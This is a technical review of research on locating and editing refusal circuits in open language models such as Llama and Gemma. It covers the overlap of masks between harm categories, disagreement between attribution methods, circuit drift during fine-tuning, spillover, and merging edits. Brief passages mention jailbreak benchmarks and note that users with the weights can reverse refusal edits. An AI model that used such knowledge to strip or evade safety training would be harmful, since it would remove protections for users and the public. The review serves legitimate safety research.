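Siu and colleagues also argue that the refusal direction is concentrated in about half of the residual stream's dimensions. Between 51% and 54% of the dimensions hold 95% of its squared length, and erasing the direction in only those dimensions retained most of the effect. However, in a vector with entries drawn at random from a normal distribution, about 55% of the dimensions would hold 95% of the squared length. The refusal direction is hardly more concentrated than that, so this result gives little reason to expect a special set of refusal dimensions.

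### Overlap between harm categories

Kasliwal and colleagues made a separate mask for each of five harm categories in Llama 3.1 8B and compared them. The Jaccard overlap between pairs of masks averages 0.571 and ranges from 0.540 to 0.609. Each mask has 25,395 channels, so a typical pair shares about 18,500, or 73%. They conclude that refusal relies on one largely shared network rather than five separate mechanisms.

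Two random masks of this size would overlap much less. Each contains 20% of the channels, so they would share 20% × 20% = 4% of all channels, and together they would cover 20% + 20% − 4% = 36%. The expected Jaccard overlap is therefore 4 / 36, or about 0.11.

That baseline is too low because it spreads the random masks evenly over all the layers. The real masks are concentrated in layers 1 to 6 and 31, which have only 28,672 channels in total. If 80% of each mask lay in those seven layers, two masks with that split but otherwise random channels would have an expected overlap of about 0.41. The 80% is hypothetical, but the calculation shows that similar depth alone could account for much of the 0.571. Random masks with the same number of channels in each layer as the real ones would be a fairer baseline.

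The overlap should also be compared with an upper limit, the overlap between two masks for the same category made from different halves of its prompts. Those masks would not match perfectly either. An overlap of only 0.6 between them would mean that the five categories are nearly indistinguishable, while 0.9 would mean that the differences between categories are real and fairly large.

Even an overlap far above chance would not show that the shared channels are specific to refusal. All five masks come from the same collection of refusal and compliance openings, so any channel that helps the model continue an opening could appear in every mask. Researchers could test this by making masks for unrelated behaviours, scoring the channels in the same way on formal versus casual openings, or English versus French ones. If these masks also overlapped with the refusal masks by about 0.57, the shared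 network would be one the model uses for many kinds of text. An overlap of 0.2 would make the case for a refusal network much stronger.

The EAP-IG circuits that Li and Subramani found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56, which gives some reason to expect a high overlap. However, those circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, not individual channels.

Kasliwal and colleagues also point out that an edit for one category increases refusal in others. In Llama, the edit for hate raised refusal of health prompts in a separate benchmark from 50% to 80%, as much as the edit for health did. This would be expected if the categories share a network, but both edits were also trained on the same refusal openings. Training on those openings could make the model refuse more in general, whichever weights the edit changes.

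Eswar and colleagues found clearer divisions between categories. In Qwen 3 8B, the LRP rows for hate and crime had a Jaccard overlap of 0.445, and those for medical and legal prompts overlapped by 0.287. Overlap between the two groups was at most 0.13. The same grouping was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. The C-Δθ masks show this pattern faintly, with overlaps of 0.606 for crime and hate, 0.609 for health and legal, and 0.540 to 0.561 for pairs across the two groups.

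The studies agree about which categories of harm have the most similar circuits, but not about how much those circuits overlap. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the different contrasts they use. Eswar and colleagues subtract the scores on harmless prompts, and what remains can vary with the kind of harm. In C-Δθ, both runs contain the same request, so the category has less influence on the scores. Neither overlap can be taken as the true amount of circuitry that the categories share.

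### Two methods, two sets of rows

Studies differ in their models, contrasts and eligible parts, which explains many of their disagreements, but not all. Eswar and colleagues compared LRP with integrated gradients on the same models, prompts and rows, using the same measure of refusal. Their version of integrated gradients averages gradients between an all-zero baseline and the real input, so unlike EAP-IG it needs no corrupted prompt.

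The top 1% of rows from LRP and integrated gradients had a Jaccard overlap of 3% to 6% in every model and category. Random sets would overlap by about 0.5%, so the agreement is well above chance but still very low. In Llama 3.1 8B, each set has about 13,760 rows, so a 5% overlap means about 1,300 shared rows. The methods also disagreed on depth in Llama, where LRP favoured late layers and integrated gradients favoured early ones. In Qwen, both favoured early layers.

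Yet when Eswar and colleagues set the rows selected by either method to zero in Llama, refusal of hate and crime prompts rose to between 82% and 95%, and over-refusal stayed at or below 8%. Zeroing random rows from the same layers had a much weaker effect. So each method finds rows that affect refusal, but neither finds all of them.

Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal occupies a redundant subspace, in which many different sets of rows are sufficient. The model may have several separate routes to refusal, and zeroing each set of rows may open one of them. Alternatively, the selected rows may favour compliance, so that removing enough of them shifts the model towards refusal, and it might not matter much which ones. A researcher could test these explanations by zeroing half of each of two sets together. Under the second explanation, this mixture should work about as well as either full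 set, but if each set opens a separate route, the two halves might do very little.

Under either account, the phrase "the refusal circuit" is misleading because it implies that a model has one such circuit and that a good enough method would find it. Eswar and colleagues show that two almost entirely different sets of rows can both pass a sufficiency test. They did not test whether either set is necessary, and they explicitly do not claim to have found a unique mechanism. "A circuit sufficient for refusal on these prompts" is more accurate, if the researcher also names the scoring method and the parts it could select.

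The redundancy matters more for auditing refusal than for strengthening it. Someone who wants to strengthen refusal can use any set of weights that works. But a developer who checks that one circuit is unchanged after further training has not shown that refusal is unchanged, because the training may have altered a different set of weights that affects refusal just as much.

Cheng and colleagues found an overlap of about 90% between steering circuits. This does not contradict this picture, because they used one scoring method throughout, and LRP or another method might have selected different edges.

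### How training changes the circuit

A refusal circuit also depends on how developers trained the model to refuse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares three training methods on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. The second method, SFT with reasoning, uses examples that explain why a request is safe or harmful before answering it. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) trains the model to prefer a good answer to a bad one.

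The researchers patched the residual stream one layer at a time, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The effect on refusal peaked in late layers in all nine models. In Llama trained with SFT or ORPO, the effect was positive at the first layer, fell to its lowest point at layer 12 and then rose. This resembles the C-Δθ mask, which is sparse in the middle layers. But very early and very late patches can have large effects for trivial reasons, as in the bomb-and-pie experiment, so the method itself partly explains the high values at both ends.

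The researchers found differences between the training methods when they patched individual heads and MLP blocks. In the table, parts with positive values promote refusal and parts with negative values suppress it.

| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | one head in layer 30 dominates (−0.33) | the MLP block in layer 31 dominates (+0.90) | effects spread over several MLP blocks |
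| Gemma 2 9B | all parts have similar positive effects | MLP blocks dominate, with effects from −0.44 to +0.25 | all parts have similar positive effects |
| Qwen 3 8B | late MLP blocks promote refusal | the MLP block in layer 31 suppresses refusal (−0.36) | late MLP blocks promote refusal |

In Llama, the analysis might suggest that refusal depends mainly on attention after SFT, but it would point to an MLP block after training with reasoning. The head in layer 30 suppresses refusal in all three versions of Llama, but its effect shrinks from −0.33 with SFT to −0.20 with reasoning and −0.15 with ORPO. The refusal directions show a similar division in each of the three models, where the directions after SFT and ORPO were more alike than either was to the direction after training with reasoning.

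Architecture also affects where the circuits lie. MLP blocks dominate in Qwen under every training method, whereas in Llama the balance between attention and MLP blocks shifts with the method. A circuit found in one model family may therefore not have a counterpart in the same place in another, even if both learned to refuse from the same examples.

Some of these comparisons are more reliable than others. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the ranking of parts in Gemma had a rank correlation of 0.93 after training with reasoning, but 0.45 after SFT and 0.39 after ORPO. Low stability is unsurprising where all parts have similar effects, because small changes then reorder them. The training data also differed somewhat, since ORPO needs pairs of answers and used 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000. When the researchers ran the same Gemma model twice, the answers to 18 of 256 harmless prompts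 were classified as refusal in one run and compliance in the other.

They also used the same random seed throughout, which makes the runs easier to compare but leaves open how much a circuit would change with another seed. Training each version with several seeds would show whether circuits differ more between methods than between seeds. Until then, it is safest to assume that a circuit describes one particular trained model, and that a developer who trains the model further has to find and test the circuit again.

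## What restricting the update does not guarantee

A circuit identifies the parts of a model that currently produce a behaviour, but the weights in those parts may not be the best ones to train to change that behaviour. An attention head could be essential to refusal because it passes on the information that a request is harmful, yet be a poor place to edit because many other behaviours depend on it. An MLP channel that currently contributes nothing to refusal could be a good place to edit, because training can give it a new role without disturbing much else.

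In C-Δθ, Kasliwal and colleagues train only the channels with the highest EAP-IG scores, so the method relies on these being largely the same weights that are useful for editing. The edit they add to the model is the difference between a copy trained on refusal openings and one trained on compliant openings, multiplied by a chosen strength. Training the same number of the lowest-scoring channels instead also raises refusal, though usually by less, so a weight can be useful for editing without having a high score.

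### Locating a behaviour and editing it

Peter Hase and colleagues raised this problem for factual knowledge in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They questioned whether causal tracing, which locates a fact by patching activations, finds the right weights to edit.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the doubt for some methods but found that another kind of localisation did help. The researchers edited facts in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. In one task, they trained a model to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes while keeping its other answers. In another, they changed the sport of every athlete who played a given sport, for example from basketball to golf. They also edited facts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true statements with false alternatives.

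They compared two ways of choosing which weights to train. The first, which they call output tracing, selects the parts with the largest effect on the model's answer. It includes causal tracing and attribution patching, the method that EAP extends to edges. The second looks for the parts that retrieve the fact. According to them, certain MLP blocks first add the athlete's sport to the residual stream, and later parts extract it and turn it into an answer.

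To find the retrieval stage for athletes, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations. They selected the MLP blocks in the layers where accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such classifiers, so for that dataset they used patching to find the parts of the model that affect the answer directly, and then the MLP blocks that act through those parts. The retrieval, output-tracing and random selections all contained the same number of weights.

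Training the retrieval blocks gave the most robust edits. The models were less likely to return to the old answer when the question was changed to multiple choice. When Guo and colleagues retrained an edited model on half of the old facts, the other half came back more slowly or not at all. Edits to parts chosen by output tracing were often no better than training the whole model, and sometimes worse. Guo and colleagues think output tracing tends to select the shared parts that extract and format answers. Changing those parts alters the answer in one format but leaves the old fact in the residual stream, so another question can still elicit it.

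EAP-IG is also a form of output tracing, since it scores each part by its effect on the model's prediction. C-Δθ measures that effect after a refusal has already begun, so its mask may favour channels that continue a refusal over channels that detect harm. If refusals work like facts in this respect, which nobody has shown, the edits might fail when a harmful request comes in an unfamiliar form. The results so far suggest otherwise. On 500 WildJailbreak prompts, whose jailbreak phrasing differs greatly from the training text, the five edits to Llama 3.1 8B raised refusal from 32.0% to between 53.4% and 92.4%. Adding a refusal may also be easier than removing a fact, because the developer only has to change the model's behaviour, not its stored knowledge.

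### How circuits move during fine-tuning

Training can also change the circuit itself. A developer who finds a circuit and then trains only that circuit assumes that the parts that matter before training will still matter afterwards. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested this assumption on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

They used 15 datasets, from arithmetic and list reversal to film reviews and factual questions, none of which involves refusal. In a typical run, they trained the model on a target task and on a second task whose performance they wanted to preserve, usually the school science questions of OpenBookQA. They trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) and took measurements at 20 points in each. Each component of their circuits is a single weight matrix, such as the query matrix of one attention head or the down projection of one MLP block. For their main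 results, they found the circuits with EdgePruning, which uses training to determine which edges can be cut, rather than with EAP-IG.

Chen and colleagues measure movement with circuit distance. They estimate the effect of patching each edge before and after training, then add up the absolute changes:

circuit distance = Σ |effect after − effect before|

Suppose three edges have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before training and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 afterwards. The distance is 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8. This distance is then rescaled so that tasks with large logits don't automatically have large distances.

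The second measure, circuit stability, is the rank correlation between the edge effects of two circuits found in the same model. Each circuit comes from a different random fifth of the task's data. A value near 1 means the edges rank in nearly the same order in both circuits.

When Chen and colleagues trained all the weights, the circuit moved in every task. The table gives results for Mistral 7B on two tasks they class as skills (induction and list reversal) and two they class as knowledge. Distances are in units of 0.00001.

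| Task | Attention distance | MLP distance | Attention stability | MLP stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction (completing a repeated name) | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| FEVER (facts) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| zsRE (facts) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Attention moved about twice as far as the MLP blocks on skill tasks and two to three times as far on knowledge tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that MLP blocks move less because they contain far more weights, which makes what they store harder to relocate.

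Training Mistral only on examples it already answered correctly still moved its circuits. For three tasks, training on 500 such examples produced attention distances between 0.80 and 1.06 and lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points. In one of these tasks, choosing a pronoun to match a name, the MLP blocks moved slightly further than attention (0.89 against 0.80), which is an exception to the usual pattern.

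The number of abilities to preserve also mattered. When Chen and colleagues targeted induction and increased the number of other tasks in training from none to ten, attention distance rose from 1.43 to 1.85 and MLP distance from 0.64 to 0.86. This is discouraging for anyone editing a chat model, where the aim is usually to preserve everything except one behaviour.

Some of the measured movement may be noise. Méloux and colleagues showed that new samples of prompts can produce a different circuit without any change in the weights, and the stability scores show the same effect here. Attention circuits are less stable, so noise could also explain part of their greater distance. A shortage of data is an unlikely cause, because when Chen and colleagues varied the amount of training data from 500 to 100,000 examples on one task, attention distance fell only from 1.57 to 1.50. A more direct baseline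 would be the distance between two circuits found from different samples before any training.

Another weakness is that the totals for attention and MLP blocks are not directly comparable unless the values were averaged first. The formula adds up edges without dividing by their number, and a model has far more attention matrices than MLP matrices.

### A circuit against random parts

The circuit's movement matters only if it makes the original circuit a poor guide to which weights to train. To check this, Chen and colleagues trained Mistral by updating all the weights, only the circuit's 800 matrices (out of roughly 4,000 in the model), or only 800 random matrices with the same balance of attention and MLP.

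On arithmetic, both restricted updates did better than training everything, but the circuit had no clear advantage over the random selection. The researchers then repeated the comparison at nine sizes, from 500 to 4,000 matrices. Arithmetic accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.76 with the circuit and between 0.72 and 0.75 with random matrices. The researchers suggest that training fewer weights makes optimisation easier, whichever weights are chosen. A developer who compared a restricted update only with full fine-tuning could therefore credit the circuit with a benefit that comes from training fewer weights.

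The same experiment provides little evidence about whether other abilities were preserved. Accuracy on OpenBookQA was between 0.24 and 0.27 under both methods, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among its four options.

Chen and colleagues attribute the result to finding the circuit before training. Such a circuit leaves out parts that training would later have used, and freezing those parts forces the model to adapt in some other way. Consistent with this, circuits moved further under restricted training than under full fine-tuning. They also report that the circuit overtakes random selection once it contains 3,000 to 3,500 matrices, enough to include the missing parts. But the differences at that size are only a few hundredths, and the circuit is then about 80% of the model.

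In a better test of the explanation, the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, found the circuit in the resulting model, and used it to decide which matrices to train, starting again from the original model. On arithmetic, this clearly improved accuracy on both the target task and OpenBookQA. The result supports the idea that the original circuit was out of date, although they report it for only one task. Choosing weights this way also requires the full fine-tuning run that a restricted update is supposed to replace.

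The choice of attribution method may matter too. On arithmetic, the circuit distance was 1.27 when Chen and colleagues chose the matrices with EAP, 1.42 with ACDC and 1.55 with EdgePruning. EAP also had the lowest distance on the pronoun task. They point out that EAP uses gradients, as fine-tuning does, so its scores may partly predict which weights training will change. The accuracy results are less consistent. EAP scored higher than EdgePruning on pronouns (0.91 against 0.84) but slightly lower on arithmetic (0.73 against 0.74). EAP-IG was not tested, but it also uses gradients, so the EdgePruning results may understate how useful an EAP-IG mask would be.

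### Why MLP-heavy tasks may flatter the method

Other researchers have reported that circuits do much better than random selections for editing facts and for unlearning (training a model to lose some knowledge or ability). Chen and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' reliance on factual knowledge, which depends heavily on MLP blocks. MLP circuits move relatively little, so an old circuit remains roughly correct. They call this an "illusion of effectiveness" because the same method may fail on tasks that depend on attention.

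They tested the idea by making models unlearn induction and the biological knowledge in WMDP-Bio, a set of questions related to hazardous research. In the table, forgetting is 1 minus the model's accuracy on the material it should lose.

| Unlearned material | Weights trained | Forgetting | OpenBookQA accuracy | Attention distance | MLP distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | all | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
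| WMDP-Bio | random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| WMDP-Bio | circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Induction | all | 0.873 | 0.324 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Induction | random | 0.952 | 0.359 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Induction | circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 | 1.56 | 1.11 |

On forgetting, the circuit beat random weights by 2.0 percentage points for biology but by only 0.3 for induction. Chen and colleagues predicted a difference in this direction, but a two-point lead is small. For biology, training all the weights also preserved OpenBookQA performance slightly better than training the circuit. These results are fairly weak evidence for a general rule about MLP-heavy tasks.

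"Illusion" is also too strong a word. If MLP circuits stay mostly in place, a circuit found before training is a useful guide for tasks that rely on them, as Chen and colleagues accept in their appendix. But it would be a mistake to expect the same benefit for every behaviour.

C-Δθ's masks contain only MLP output channels. If MLP blocks change slowly, as in Chen and colleagues' account, the channels that matter for refusal before the edit should mostly still matter afterwards. This is a hopeful inference from other tasks, since they studied neither refusal nor chat models, and there are three reasons to be cautious about it.

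Circuit distance treats each MLP matrix as a single part, while C-Δθ selects individual rows within one. Refusal could therefore shift from some of a matrix's channels to others without changing the matrix's total importance, and circuit distance would not detect the shift.

Second, restricting the update to MLP channels does not mean that refusal depends only on MLPs. Siu and colleagues traced most of the signal that separates harmful from harmless prompts to attention layers. C-Δθ leaves those layers frozen, so the edited channels depend on whatever signal reaches them. If full fine-tuning would have improved that signal by changing attention, the mask prevents that improvement.

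Third, it isn't clear whether refusal resembles recalling a fact or carrying out a skill. Recognising that a request is about explosives may depend on stored knowledge, but connecting that knowledge to the user's purpose requires moving information between tokens. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, the balance between attention and MLP blocks in Llama changed with the training method, which suggests that the location of refusal circuits can vary considerably.

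Researchers could check whether the mask still applies after the edit by running EAP-IG again on the edited model and comparing the new mask with the old one. As a baseline, they could measure the overlap between two masks made from different halves of the prompts before the edit. If the old and new masks overlapped about as much as those two, the old mask would still apply to the edited model.

### Few changed weights, many changed answers

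Even a mask that stays accurate limits only which weights change, not which prompts the change affects. An MLP block computes each output channel as w · a, where a is a list of the block's internal activations for one token and w is a row of the output weight matrix. If the edit adds δ to the row, the channel becomes:

(w + δ) · a = w · a + δ · a

The edit adds the term δ · a at every token of every prompt, although the term can be zero. The edit is selective only if activations align with δ on harmful prompts and not on harmless ones.

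Suppose an edit has δ = (0.2, −0.3). A request for help with a burglary produces activations of (5, 1), so the edit adds 0.7 to the channel. A request for a recipe produces (1, 1), so the edit subtracts 0.1. A medical question produces (4, 1), so the edit adds 0.5, which is most of what it adds for the burglary request, even though the training data contained no medical questions.

The number of changed weights is also small only relative to the size of the model. The mask for Llama 3.1 8B contains 25,395 channels with 14,336 weights each, for a total of about 364 million weights, or 4.5% of the model. Conditional steering, one of Kasliwal and colleagues' comparison methods, checks whether a prompt looks harmful and adds its vector only if it does. C-Δθ has no such check, so all its selectivity has to come from the weights.

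### Spillover between categories

The main tests of C-Δθ measure each edit on its own harm category. To see what the edits do elsewhere, Kasliwal and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. The Crime edit raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on the whole benchmark from 75.0% to 95.2%.

The table compares the Crime edit with the edit made for each category. A plus sign means the subset includes some neighbouring categories, such as tax evasion in Legal+.

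| Model | Prompts | No edit | Crime edit | Edit for that category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Health | 50.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Legal+ | 65.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hate+ | 76.2% | 95.0% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sexual+ | 67.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Health | 10.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Legal+ | 30.0% | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Hate+ | 65.0% | 92.5% | 83.8% |
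| Gemma 3 4B | Sexual+ | 70.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% |

In seven of the eight rows, the Crime edit raised refusal at least as much as the edit made for the category being tested. Some of the subsets are very small. Health is one category with about ten prompts, so the difference between 80% and 90% is one answer, and Legal+ has at most 30 prompts. Kasliwal and colleagues also chose a separate strength for each edit, and a stronger edit would naturally affect other categories more. But the pattern across both models is hard to reconcile with the idea that each edit affects only its own category.

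This spillover benefits a developer who wants a general increase in safety, because every SORRY-Bench prompt is a request that somebody might want a model to refuse. But a company that wants its model to refuse help with crime and still discuss the law would be worse off.

The low over-refusal rates do not rule out refusals of harmless questions on or near the edited topic. After the Crime edit, Llama refused only 2.6% of harmless prompts, but those prompts are generic instructions, such as one asking for three adjectives to describe a day. The result therefore does not show how the model would respond to "What is the penalty for burglary?" or "How do locks work?". Harmless questions on the edited topic and neighbouring topics would be a much more demanding test.

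Kasliwal and colleagues interpret the spillover as direct evidence of a shared refusal circuit, but training every edit on the same refusal openings could also cause it. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmful prompts with refusal openings alone, with no mask and every layer free to change, it refused more than 90% of harmless prompts, whichever harm category they trained on.

To help separate the two explanations, researchers could train weights in the Crime mask on health prompts and weights in the Health mask on crime prompts, then compare the results with the original edits. If the choice of mask had little effect on which categories changed, the training data would be the more likely cause. They could also edit the model to refuse a harmless topic, such as cooking. If that also raised refusal of crime prompts, the spillover could not be due to circuitry that deals only with harm.

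### Effects on general abilities

Kasliwal and colleagues tested general abilities with MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit). The results for Llama 3.1 8B are:

| Edit | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 63.1 | 84.4 | 73.9 |
| Crime | 2.6% | 64.1 | 83.2 | 73.0 |
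| Hate | 1.0% | 63.2 | 84.3 | 74.3 |
| Health | 10.8% | 62.3 | 83.6 | 68.9 |
| Legal | 6.2% | 63.5 | 84.0 | 68.9 |
| Sexual | 7.2% | 62.3 | 83.8 | 65.4 |

MMLU stays within 1.5 points of the original score in both this model and Gemma 3 4B. IFEval falls by 5.0 points after the Health and Legal edits and by 8.5 after the Sexual edit. Someone who looked only at MMLU and GSM8K would conclude that the edits did almost no damage.

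Refusals may account for part of the fall in IFEval scores. The three edits with the largest drops on IFEval also cause the most over-refusal. A refusal will usually fail an IFEval instruction, whereas MMLU scores usually depend only on which option the model rates highest, so it cannot refuse. If the Sexual edit made Llama refuse an extra 6% of IFEval prompts, and the model would otherwise have passed about three quarters of them, the score would fall by 4 or 5 points, roughly half of the actual drop.

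The same explanation does not work for Gemma 3 4B. The Legal edit raised its over-refusal from 0.4% to 11.2%, yet its IFEval score rose from 74.3 to 75.2. Reading Llama's failed answers would show whether it refused the prompts or answered them without following the instruction. Failing to follow the instruction would be more worrying, because it would mean the edit had damaged an ability unrelated to safety.

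MMLU scores changed more in some of the other models, always upwards. Gemma 2 9B scored 33.4 before any edit and between 34.4 and 41.0 afterwards. Training on refusal openings is unlikely to have taught the model chemistry or law. Its original score is close to the 25 expected from guessing and far below the 53.2 of the smaller Gemma 3 4B, so the test probably did not suit the model's way of answering. These gains should not count as evidence that the edit is harmless.

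### Merging two edits

A developer may want one model with stronger refusal in several categories. Kasliwal and colleagues combine two edits channel by channel. If both edits change a channel, they average the two changes. If only one does, they halve its change. These two rules amount to the same formula, since a missing change counts as zero:

merged edit = (edit 1 + edit 2) / 2

The merged model therefore receives each edit at half strength. Kasliwal and colleagues report these results for the Sexual and Health edits, with each single edit at the strength used for merging:

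| Model | Edit | Over-refusal | Refusal, Sexual | Refusal, Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | none | 0.4% | 8.0% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Sexual | 6.4% | 88.2% | not reported |
| Gemma 3 4B | Health | 6.0% | not reported | 53.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | merged | 1.6% | 82.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 0.6% | 1.6% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Sexual | 2.4% | 51.8% | not reported |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Health | 3.0% | not reported | 35.8% |
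| Llama 3.2 3B | merged | 3.0% | 32.6% | 28.6% |

Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that merging makes the edits more selective for Gemma, because over-refusal fell from about 6% to 1.6% while refusal of harmful prompts remained fairly high. But halving the edits could produce the same result without any benefit from combining them. Over-refusal often rises steeply once an edit passes a certain strength, so weakening the edit can remove most of the over-refusal while losing only some of the effect on harmful prompts. Testing each single edit at half strength would show how much merging contributes. The loss on health prompts is also larger than they describe, at 13.4 percentage points rather than about 10.

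In Llama 3.2 3B, the merged edit was clearly worse than the single ones. It lost 19.2 points on sexual content and 7.2 on health without reducing over-refusal. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute this to their method's smaller gains in less clear-cut categories.

The Crime and Hate edits combined much better in the same model. Refusal of crime prompts fell only from 81.2% to 80.6%, and refusal of hate prompts from 88.2% to 82.0%. If the edits worked independently, halving both would probably have reduced refusal more, so they seem to reinforce each other. Kasliwal and colleagues see the easy merging as further evidence of a shared circuit, since edits to the same channels should interfere little if they push in the same direction. Again, the shared refusal openings could also make the edits easy to merge.

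### After release

Anyone who has the weights of an edited model can reverse the edit, so it does not protect against a determined user of an open model. Kasliwal and colleagues did not test whether freezing the edited weights would preserve refusal through later fine-tuning. The movement that Chen and colleagues observed is a reason to doubt that it would, because training could change the unfrozen parts that refusal also depends on.
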